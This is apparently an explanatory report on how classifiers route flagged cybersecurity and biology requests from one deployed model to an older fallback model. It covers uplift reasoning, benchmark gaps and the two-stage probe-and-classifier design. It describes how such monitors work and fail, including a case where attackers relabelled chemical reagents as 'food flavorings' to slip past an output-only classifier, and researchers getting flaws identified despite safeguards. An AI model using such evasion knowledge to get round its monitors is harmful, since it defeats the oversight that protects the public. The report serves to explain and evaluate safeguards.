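# How Claude Fable 5 hands flagged cybersecurity and biology requests to Claude Opus 4.8

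## What Fable 5 is and why some of its answers come from Opus 4.8

Claude Fable 5 is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic released to the public on June 9, 2026. It answers most requests itself, but on a few subjects, mainly cybersecurity and biology, a separate automated system stops it and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable Anthropic model.

Suppose a pharmacology student opened the Claude app in launch week, chose Fable 5 and asked how a toxin in snake venom can make a person's blood pressure crash. This is textbook material, and research on it led to the hypertension drug captopril, but the question would very probably have triggered the biology safeguard. Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, a launch guide for developers, listed "lab methods or molecular mechanisms" among the things the company's checks block and warned that every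 biology topic would go to Opus 4.8. The student would have seen a notice that the model had switched, then an answer labeled Opus 4.8. The app reruns the request in the same conversation, according to the help-page text that Constellation Research quoted that month, so the student would not have had to retype it.

The answer was probably fine, because Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model at the time and a question like this one doesn't need the strongest. The switch is a bigger loss on harder work. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports an interview in which Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, put Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 and other leading models at 10 to 20 points. She didn't say on which tests. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grows as tasks get longer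 and more complex.

### One model under two names

Anthropic launched Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long safety document for the launch, calls them two configurations of one model and states that Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights" as Mythos 5. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model can do. So Anthropic restricts Fable 5 by putting extra safeguards around the model, not by removing its knowledge of viruses or software flaws. It lifts some of these safeguards for vetted users of Mythos 5.

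Which safeguards Anthropic lifts depends on the user. Organizations that defend important software get Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. For biologists, Anthropic planned a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on. The launch post calls this version Fable 5 in one place and Mythos 5 in another, so users can't always tell from the name which safeguards are running.

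Anthropic had withheld models of this strength, which it calls Mythos-class, from the public since April 2026. That month it gave an earlier one, Claude Mythos Preview, to roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in critical software before attackers can use them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), posted on June 2, said the company was adding about 150 more organizations. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguard sufficient for such a model.

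Anthropic's own tests put Mythos 5 modestly ahead of Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tasks, so the underlying model had not become less dangerous in the meantime. According to the company, the protection around it had changed. Penn told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place". The case for the public release therefore depends almost entirely on the safeguards. If a dangerous request gets past all of them, it reaches a model at least as capable as the one Anthropic had been holding back.

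### Flags, fallbacks and the two kinds of error

The main safeguard here is the classifier, a separate AI system, smaller than the main model, that checks a conversation for particular kinds of content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's cybersecurity classifiers check both what a user asks for and what the model produces. A flag is a classifier's decision that a request or an answer falls in a withheld area. Fallback means rerunning the flagged request on a less capable model. It is on by default in the Claude apps, but developers who use Fable 5 through the API, which lets their own software call the model, have to turn it on or build it themselves.

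A flag comes from a classifier outside the model, unlike an ordinary refusal, which comes from the model itself because Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests. The classifier can stop Fable 5 before it starts answering or partway through an answer it would otherwise have finished. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so a user can still get a refusal after a fallback.

At launch, requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Fable 5's outputs to copy its abilities) fell back to Opus 4.8. A fourth safeguard, for requests about building frontier AI systems, at first weakened Fable 5's answers without telling the user. Goldman reported a backlash from AI researchers within hours of the release, and Anthropic gave up the secrecy almost at once. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*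 (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement, in which the company promised that these requests too would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

A student's question about snake venom can be blocked because much of biology is dual-use, meaning that it is useful for protective or scientific work and also for causing harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) includes the example of captopril, a drug whose development required scientists to isolate the venom components that make blood pressure collapse. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Computer security has the same problem, since defenders who want to repair a flaw and attackers who want to use it both have to find it first. A classifier's decision is based only on the conversation, and someone with bad intentions can write like a researcher. Anthropic expects capable attackers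 to do this.

Anthropic is trying to prevent uplift, meaning help toward causing harm that a person could not have got elsewhere. A fact in every pharmacology textbook provides no uplift, however unpleasant it is. Handing a suspicious request to Opus 4.8 can make sense for the same reason. That model was already on general sale, so a malicious user who receives its answer gains nothing they couldn't have had by choosing it themselves. Fallback limits the help to what Opus 4.8 would give but doesn't eliminate it, so the argument depends on Opus 4.8 being safe enough on these subjects. Anthropic thinks it is, and has given evidence that Fable 5, the stronger model, could provide serious uplift in both biology and cybersecurity.

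Classifiers make two kinds of mistakes. The student's question is a false positive, a harmless request that a classifier flags. A false negative is a request that the classifier should have flagged but didn't. Some false negatives are accidents, and others come from jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks unlock a single narrow behavior, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of tasks.

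### Releasing early and blocking too much

If a classifier of a given quality is set to catch more dangerous requests, it will also flag more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag a band of requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. According to Anthropic, this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

A better classifier can reduce both errors at once, but building one takes time. For biology, Anthropic had to rewrite the classifier's rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consult experts about the changes, produce new training data, retrain the classifier and check that it still caught what it should. None of this was ready in June. Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until it was, or released the model with narrower classifiers and let through more of the dangerous requests. It chose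 to release at once and block far more than it wanted to. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

The argument for that choice depends on a false negative being much worse than a false positive. A false positive usually means the user gets a somewhat weaker answer from Opus 4.8, while a false negative could, in the worst case, help somebody build a biological weapon. If those really are the stakes, it is worth accepting many false positives. Flagging this broadly would be much harder to defend if Fable 5 refused flagged requests outright, because each false positive would then leave the user without an answer.

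Anthropic also argued that most people would hardly notice the safeguards. In its early data, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, though some kinds of user are flagged more often than others. In the rest, Anthropic wrote, Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to Opus 4.8 as a result. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman reported.

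Anthropic said in August that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed general access to Fable 5 "by weeks or months". That roughly fits the dates, since the company announced a narrower biology classifier 59 days after the launch. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Waiting would probably have delayed access by more than two months, because the release gave Anthropic traffic to learn from. The company keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives.

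Anthropic kept its promise to narrow the safeguards after launch only unevenly. In cybersecurity, the first big change broadened them. Fable 5 returned from a temporary withdrawal on July 1 with an additional classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Anthropic later loosened some restrictions in the next version, Fable 5.1, which it designed to allow certain searches for software vulnerabilities.

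The people who benefited least from the early release were largely the people Anthropic most wants to help. Anthropic has written that the greatest opportunity for AI lies in biology and medicine, yet in August, even after the update, it acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A novelist or an accountant got the new model two months sooner and gave up almost nothing for it, while a virologist got Opus, which was already available. The early release may still have been the right decision, since waiting wouldn't have given the virologist anything sooner, but the average user's experience is a poor guide to how it affected biologists.

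Anthropic also had commercial reasons to prefer an early release to a delayed one. Nolan noted that the launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, and that Fable 5 sells at twice the standard price of Opus 4.8. This doesn't show that the stated reason is false, but nearly all the evidence that the safeguards were ready came from Anthropic or from testers working with it.

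### Dates

Anthropic has changed the safeguards several times since the launch, so any figure or rule needs a date next to it.

- **April 2026:** Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 vetted partners.
- **June 9:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners.
- **June 11:** Anthropic revises the system card; flagged AI-development requests now fall back visibly to an Opus model.
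- **June 12:** Anthropic withdraws both models for all users after a US export-control order, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).
- **July 1:** Fable 5 returns, a day after the US government lifts the controls.
- **August 7:** Anthropic announces the narrower biology classifier.
- **September 1:** Fable 5.1 becomes generally available, by the date in mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.
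- **By September:** Anthropic's billing rules include a charge for some requests that a classifier stops before any output.

Anthropic announced the end of the export controls on June 30 and restored access to Fable 5 the next day, though some web pages wrongly give the date of its return as June 18. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* dates the biology update to August 6, when the new classifier went live in Anthropic's own apps and developer platform, a day before the company announced it.

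By the time of the August announcement, flagged biology requests were going to a newer model, Claude Opus 5, instead of Opus 4.8. In the autumn, Anthropic still listed Opus 4.8 as the fallback for offensive cybersecurity. A student who asked about snake venom that autumn might well have got the answer from Fable 5 itself, but if the classifier had still flagged the question, the answer would have been labelled as coming from Opus 5.

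## Deciding which requests to withhold

Sending a flagged request to Opus 4.8 prevents harm only if Fable 5 would have given dangerous help that Opus 4.8 can't. The design therefore implies that Anthropic should withhold a request from Fable 5 if it would add serious uplift over Opus 4.8, and let Fable 5 answer the rest. In the launch post, Anthropic defined uplift more loosely, by comparison with other sources such as search engines. In the system card, Anthropic used the stricter comparison and concluded that, with the classifiers running, Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 would.

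The two versions of the test can give different results. Opus 4.8 can do many things a search engine can't, so an answer might count as uplift over the internet and still not be worth withholding from Fable 5's users. The stricter test requires comparing Opus 4.8 with the model behind Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 without its safeguards. Anthropic published a lot of evidence of this kind for cybersecurity and much less for biology.

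### Cybersecurity

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw to make a program do something its owner didn't intend. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate skills. In Anthropic's results, Mythos 5 is modestly better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws and far better at writing exploits.

| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
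| OSS-Fuzz, lower bar | Find a flaw without hints and crash the program | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz, higher bar | Use the flaw to write to the program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench | Get as far as possible toward full control (mean flags out of 16) | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Firefox 147 | Produce a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, and each model gets one try per task. Lee and Brumley (2026) point out in *ExploitBench* that success there mainly means making the program crash. Opus 4.8 could already do that in most cases, which left little room for a better model to score higher. OSS-Fuzz, which Anthropic built from about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects, is harder because the model isn't told what is wrong or where. The gap between the models is wider there, at 14 to 19 points.

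Lee and Brumley designed a benchmark to measure what comes after the crash. They took 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and divided exploitation into 16 milestones, called flags. The lowest flags are for running the faulty code, and the highest is for arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any code on the target. The model gets the patch that fixed the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It has 300 turns to build an exploit with V8's normal defenses switched on.

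Five of the 16 flags cover reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw, so Opus 4.8's average of 5.56 is about what a model would score if it crashed the program nearly every time and got hardly any further. Mythos 5 reached arbitrary code execution on more than half of the 41 flaws. It scored 10.75 when the test software prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early, and 10.44 without that prompting.

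For the Firefox test, Anthropic gave each model 50 categories of crash that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in version 147 of the browser, and ran five trials on each category. A full score required an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Mythos 5 managed this in 221 of the 250 trials (88.4%), and Opus 4.8 in about 22. Opus 4.8 often got partial control but failed to turn it into a working exploit. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defenses, so the 88.4% doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 could break into an ordinary person's Firefox.

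The gap between the two models is 6 points on CyberGym and 80 on Firefox, partly because the Firefox test requires more steps to go right. Suppose an exploit takes ten equally hard steps. A model that gets each step right 98.8% of the time will finish about 88% of its exploits, while one that gets each step right 78.4% of the time will finish about 9%. A difference of 20 points on each step becomes a tenfold difference in finished exploits. Real exploits aren't this regular, and Opus 4.8 seems to fail mostly at the late stages, but the same effect would make the models look much closer on a test that ends at the crash than on one that requires a full exploit.

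The uplift test clearly supports withholding exploit development but only weakly supports withholding the reproduction of a known crash. Anthropic blocked both at launch. It wrote in the launch post that it had designed the cybersecurity classifiers to cover exploitation and broader offensive work, including reconnaissance and moving between machines inside a network. The classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber evaluations the company tried, including those where Mythos 5 was not far ahead.

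After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic gave a fuller list that sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories. The list describes the classifiers at that time, so the launch version may have differed in places.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out of a network | Block all of it |
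| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, managing patches, analyzing logs, responding to incidents, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false positives |

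These classifiers do not cover fraud, cheating in games or web scraping, though other classifiers block some of the activities on Anthropic's out-of-scope list.

The search for vulnerabilities is the clearest example of the uplift test. If many widely available models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too, because defenders gain more from knowing about it than attackers do. If only Fable 5 can find it, Anthropic wants the search blocked. The rule is sensible but hard to apply. When someone asks Fable 5 to check a program for flaws, neither that person nor the classifier can predict whether a weaker model would have found the same ones.

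Anthropic blocks the worst category of requests, ransomware and sabotage, because they help attackers far more than defenders. It does so whether or not Fable 5 is better at them than Opus 4.8. For these requests, the fallback has to rely on Opus 4.8's own safeguards.

The two formal risk tiers in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework don't explain the cybersecurity block either. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques but still needs people to carry out a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run operations entirely by itself and develop new offensive methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but added the blocks anyway because its test results were so strong. Opus 4.8 is weaker than Mythos 5, so it can't belong in a higher tier, yet Mythos 5 writes ten times as many working Firefox exploits. The tiers are therefore too broad to be of much use in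 deciding which requests to hand to an older model.

### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic's rules for biology and chemistry were much cruder than its rules for cybersecurity, which included a list of allowed topics. The biology and chemistry rules had no such list. At launch, Fable 5 handed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic later wrote that it had released the model with "almost all biology queries blocked".

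Anthropic judges the danger here against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use existing chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to a well-resourced team developing and deploying a new weapon.

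Anthropic can't be fully confident whether Mythos 5 has reached CB-1, but treats it as though it has, as it has done with many earlier models. It concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also thinks the model can probably speed up expert teams working on new weapons and materially raise their chances of success.

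Anthropic based its decision mainly on two weaknesses in Mythos 5. The model was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely came up with anything that expert reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgment. It tended to accept whatever plan the user proposed, sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them, and gave overoptimistic timelines that reviewers forced it to retract. In one trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also gave some weight to its experience that AI models do worse in real work than on well-defined tests.

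The strongest evidence on the other side was a tabletop exercise about protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to write a complete protection strategy. Three pairs had specialist knowledge of plant disease, and the biologists in the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded two of the three generalist pairs above all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5.

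Anthropic took this to suggest that Mythos 5 had canceled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but six teams is a very small sample. If all six were equally good and luck decided the ranking, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. So the exercise gives little reason to think that generalists with Mythos 5 are better than specialists with it, and it can't rule out that specialists keep a modest edge. Every team also had Mythos 5, so there was no group working unaided or with Opus 4.8 to show how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been. Nobody tested the teams' plans in a laboratory or a field.

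The other important result came from a prediction task that Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, using a harmless type of virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. Models received 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell and had to estimate whether each would assemble properly. They had no measured results for those variants to learn from and could submit only once per attempt. Anthropic ran eight attempts per model under each of five conditions, with different tools and data. In some conditions the model could use only its own reasoning, while in others it also had a specialized protein model or public data from which to train one.

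In the launch post, Anthropic emphasized that Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models on this task by reasoning alone. But according to the system card, every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onward did too, including Opus 4.8. A more telling difference appeared when Anthropic gave the models a public dataset on a related but different virus, which could easily mislead them. Opus 4.8 and several other models then did worse than they had without data, or worse than the basic protein model. Mythos 5 held steady and performed best in every condition. Anthropic read this as a sign of better scientific judgment, which would matter to an expert team.

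This task at least compares the right two models, but it has limits. Anthropic had no human scores to compare with the models' scores, shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and the company describes success at the task as necessary but not sufficient for designing new shells.

Anthropic's ordinary life-science tests show a much smaller lead over Opus 4.8 than the exploit tests do:

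| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing single-cell data | 59.3% | 58.2% |
| Organic chemistry | 90.1% | 86.2% |
| Biology puzzles that human experts couldn't solve | 46.1% | 40.0% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| Explaining function from molecular structure | 87.2% | 79.0% |
| Answering questions from patents | 79.8% | 68.8% |

On a test of virology questions with images, Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, more than twice the human expert average of 0.221, and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. The best evidence for a larger gap between the models is a blinded comparison that Anthropic mentioned at launch, in which its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. This seems to conflict a little with the finding that Mythos 5 is weak at new ideas, but both can be true if Opus-class models are weaker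 still.

The evidence on chemistry has a similar gap. Seven chemists with PhDs worked with Mythos 5 and three with only the internet, and the model gave significant uplift over the internet. This result meets the looser definition of uplift, but it doesn't show what the same chemists could have done with Opus 4.8.

If Anthropic had applied the uplift test to biology as strictly as its cybersecurity results allow, it would have struggled to justify blocking almost the whole subject. The case for the block depends more on how bad a mistake could be and how little anyone can verify. Anthropic couldn't test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work, and because a false negative could do much more harm than a false positive, this uncertainty favors blocking.

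Anthropic made the block so wide because it no longer trusted a narrow filter to be enough. All of its recent frontier models, including Fable 5, have had a filter for a narrow set of weapons-related questions. But in the launch post, Anthropic said it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and that models had become better at real scientific work. Both reasons suggest the concern was CB-2. A short list of forbidden topics can cover what a novice has to ask to make a known weapon, but an expert team developing something new can divide its work into steps that look like ordinary research, and many of them are. Predicting how a viral shell assembles, for example, is a step in making gene therapies. To keep that ability from the wrong team, a classifier has to withhold the research skill itself, and in June Anthropic had no classifier that could do this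 without blocking nearly everything else in biology.

Even a very wide block only affects people who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's systems. Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated state making a determined effort could have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the model's weights, though it didn't think such states were prioritizing this. Well-resourced groups are the main reason for the wide block, but the most capable of them are also the most able to get around it.

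### Distillation

The distillation safeguard protects against competitors copying a model's abilities from a large number of its answers, even if those answers are on harmless subjects. Anthropic wrote at launch that it had already identified large-scale attempts to do this with Claude to train competing models in authoritarian countries. It worries that a copy could come close to Fable 5's abilities and reach the public without comparable safeguards. A related safeguard covers requests about building frontier AI systems.

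Anthropic's launch post doesn't specify which topics or how many requests count as an attempt. It states only that requests fall back if the classifiers flag them as part of one. That wording suggests that the classifiers look for signs of a larger effort to extract the model's abilities, because a single coding or mathematics question wouldn't distinguish someone copying the model from an ordinary customer. Publishing the exact signs would help people evade detection, but without them, an honest user who sends large batches of similar questions can't tell in advance whether Fable 5 will answer.

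After fallback, someone trying to copy Fable 5 still gets answers to train on, but they come from Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Opus 4.8 may still be well worth copying. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry had suggested that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was an illegal distillation of Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its maker, Z.ai, didn't respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven. If it is true, a competitor has already used the model that Anthropic treats as its safe substitute to help build one of the strongest open models for hacking.

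### When Opus 4.8 or a rival is dangerous too

The uplift test concerns only the difference between two models, so an answer can pass it even when the weaker model is dangerous. Opus 4.8 produced a full Firefox exploit in about 22 of 250 trials, and an attacker can try many times and needs only one success. Anthropic evidently thinks the model could do damage, since it gave Opus 4.8 its own cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how verified security professionals could have these safeguards relaxed, and the company recommended this route at launch for the dual-use work that Fable 5 wouldn't do.

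This doesn't defeat the argument for fallback, because users could already get the same answers from Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 is too dangerous on some subject, Anthropic should strengthen that model's own safeguards.

A more serious problem appears over several generations of models, because each new model can become the fallback for the next, as Opus 5 did for biology by August. If Anthropic asked only whether the latest model was much more dangerous than the one before, a series of acceptable increases could add up to a level of danger that nobody would have accepted at the start. The uplift test therefore has to be used alongside fixed thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2, which guard against this because they don't move when the fallback model improves.

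The other challenge is that withholding help in Fable 5 achieves little if a malicious user can get the same help from another company's model. In June, after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. For the one flaw that Fable 5 had shown how to exploit, every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Under the uplift test, Anthropic had no reason to withhold this help. It still trained a classifier to block the technique, at a time when the US government had placed export controls on Fable 5 because of the researchers' report.

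For harder attacks, the best outside evidence comes from tests of early versions of Mythos 5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in the system card. On expert-level tasks, Mythos 5 did about as well as Mythos Preview and better than GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model AISI had tested. It also completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May. With only ten attempts each, chance could easily explain that gap, so the expert-level tasks are better evidence that Mythos 5 is ahead.

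AISI's simulated networks are also easier to attack than most real ones because they have no human defenders and the model starts with access to the network. AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly secured company networks under those conditions. Mythos 5 and every other model AISI had tried failed to complete an attack on a similar network with some basic defenses added. Mythos 5 also made only limited progress against a simulated industrial control system.

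The lead over other public models may have narrowed within weeks. In a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, first published in July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported that four publicly released closed models had now completed "The Last Ones" (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The institutes didn't name the four models. One may well be Fable 5, since they tested American models with the safeguards off, but the two best scores belong to different models, so at least one other public model was about as good at this task.

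A malicious user may not be able to get equal help from those American models, because their public versions have safeguards switched on. If companies measured uplift against one another's unprotected models, each could justify dropping its own safeguards by pointing to the others' equally dangerous models. It is better to measure uplift against what an attacker can actually use, which is mostly open-weight models, since anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

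In the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were well behind the leading US models at writing exploits. The Decoder reported that the US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, against 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 didn't reach arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. However, Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits. Anthropic reported an ExploitBench score of 40% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for Mythos 5. If the two teams scored the test in the same way, Opus 4.8 was only a little ahead of what an attacker could soon download for free and Mythos 5 was far ahead, which is close to the pattern the fallback design needs.

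Axios reported that GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading US models in two companies' tests of cybersecurity investigation and vulnerability discovery. This is consistent with the small gap on CyberGym, and it weakens the case for stopping Fable 5 from looking for flaws, except the most obscure ones.

The gap on exploits may not last long either. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners in April, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would bring an open equivalent between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

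Anthropic has accepted in principle that uplift shrinks as other tools improve. Its draft scheme for rating jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but it would rate zero today because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. By the same reasoning, Anthropic should lift some of Fable 5's cybersecurity blocks as open models catch up. AISI warned against applying its cybersecurity figures to other abilities, so they can't be used to judge when, if ever, the same would be true of biology.

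## How the classifiers detect a request

To apply these rules, Anthropic needs software that recognizes a withheld request in a live conversation, often while Fable 5 is already working on it. The system card outlines the mechanism for cybersecurity. A probe, a small detector that reads the main model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The results from the probe and the classifier together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

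Anthropic gave few other details of Fable 5's version, but modeled it on its earlier "constitutional classifiers", which it has described at length. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains a version that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper reports tests on weapons questions but none on hacking, so it helps explain how the design works but is weak evidence of its accuracy in Fable 5.

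### The probe and the larger classifier

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight it learned in training, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. For an open model with 46 layers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate language model takes about 8 billion.

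A single token can score high by accident, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training and used a running average in deployment. The probe therefore flags an exchange only when the score stays high across several tokens.

The larger classifier in the paper is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, with extra training for the task. It checks the user's messages and the model's answer together. Anthropic's previous system used a separate classifier for each side of the conversation, and attackers exploited this separation. In one case they got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looked innocent to the classifier that saw only the answer.

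When the probe escalates an exchange, the system computes a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. If the probe scores an exchange +2, where positive means harmful, and the classifier scores it −3, the combined score is −0.25, slightly on the harmless side. The researchers combined the scores because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, and together they caught more attacks than either did alone. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block anything by itself. Anthropic hasn't said how it weights the two scores in Fable 5.

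The probe's job may have changed a little since June. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the probe escalates traffic it flags as "cyber related", where the June card used "suspicious". In January, Cunningham and colleagues contrasted their probe, which screens for attempts to get past safeguards, with an OpenAI system that first filters by topic. The new wording seems closer to OpenAI's approach, though only the wording may have changed.

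### Why two stages cost less

A two-stage system uses compute to run the first detector on every exchange and the second on only those the first escalates. The first detector can escalate harmless exchanges fairly often, because escalation only means that the second detector checks them more closely. Anthropic can therefore use a first detector that needs little compute and set it to catch nearly everything dangerous.

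Cunningham and colleagues first tried this without a probe. Their first detector was a language model that cost about a third as much to run as the second, larger classifier, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. The total was 43% (33% plus 10%) of the cost of running the larger classifier on everything, and the first detector accounted for more than three quarters of that total. They then replaced the first detector with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run and escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The total fell to roughly 5.5%, which matches the eightfold saving they reported.

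| System | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both sides | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model first, larger one second | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Using two stages explains only part of the saving. A newer, more efficient classifier produced a threefold reduction between the second and third rows.

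Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a post for general readers, compares the final system with the one the company published in 2025. The older system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, while the new one would add about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The refusal rate for harmless queries fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, which Anthropic called an 87% drop. The drop is only about a third when measured against the researchers' own rebuilt version of the older system, which refused 0.073% of live queries, so the probe reduced cost much more than it reduced false positives.

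The 0.05% figure comes from December 2025, when Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic. That system filtered a narrow set of weapons questions, while Fable 5's classifiers were built to catch whole fields of ordinary work as well. At launch, they triggered in up to 5% of sessions. Anthropic hasn't published what share of traffic Fable 5's probe escalates or what its classifiers cost to run.

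### Fable 5 processes the request first

In cybersecurity, Fable 5 processes a prompt before the probe can flag it, because the probe uses Fable 5's own activations, which exist only once the model has processed the text. Fable 5 may not have started writing its answer by then. Accounts of the launch can give the impression that the classifiers screen prompts before the model receives them. *Behold Mythos!*, for example, describes how prompts to Fable 5 "pass through classifiers".

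The checks continue while Fable 5 writes. In the published design, the probe updates its score with every new token, and a single flag blocks the rest of the output. In a long task, the flag can come many steps after the user's request.

Each probe depends on one model's activations, so Anthropic has to train a new one for every model it wants to protect. When it invited outsiders to attack similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, Anthropic kept the same classifier but trained a new probe on the same data.

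### Training the classifiers

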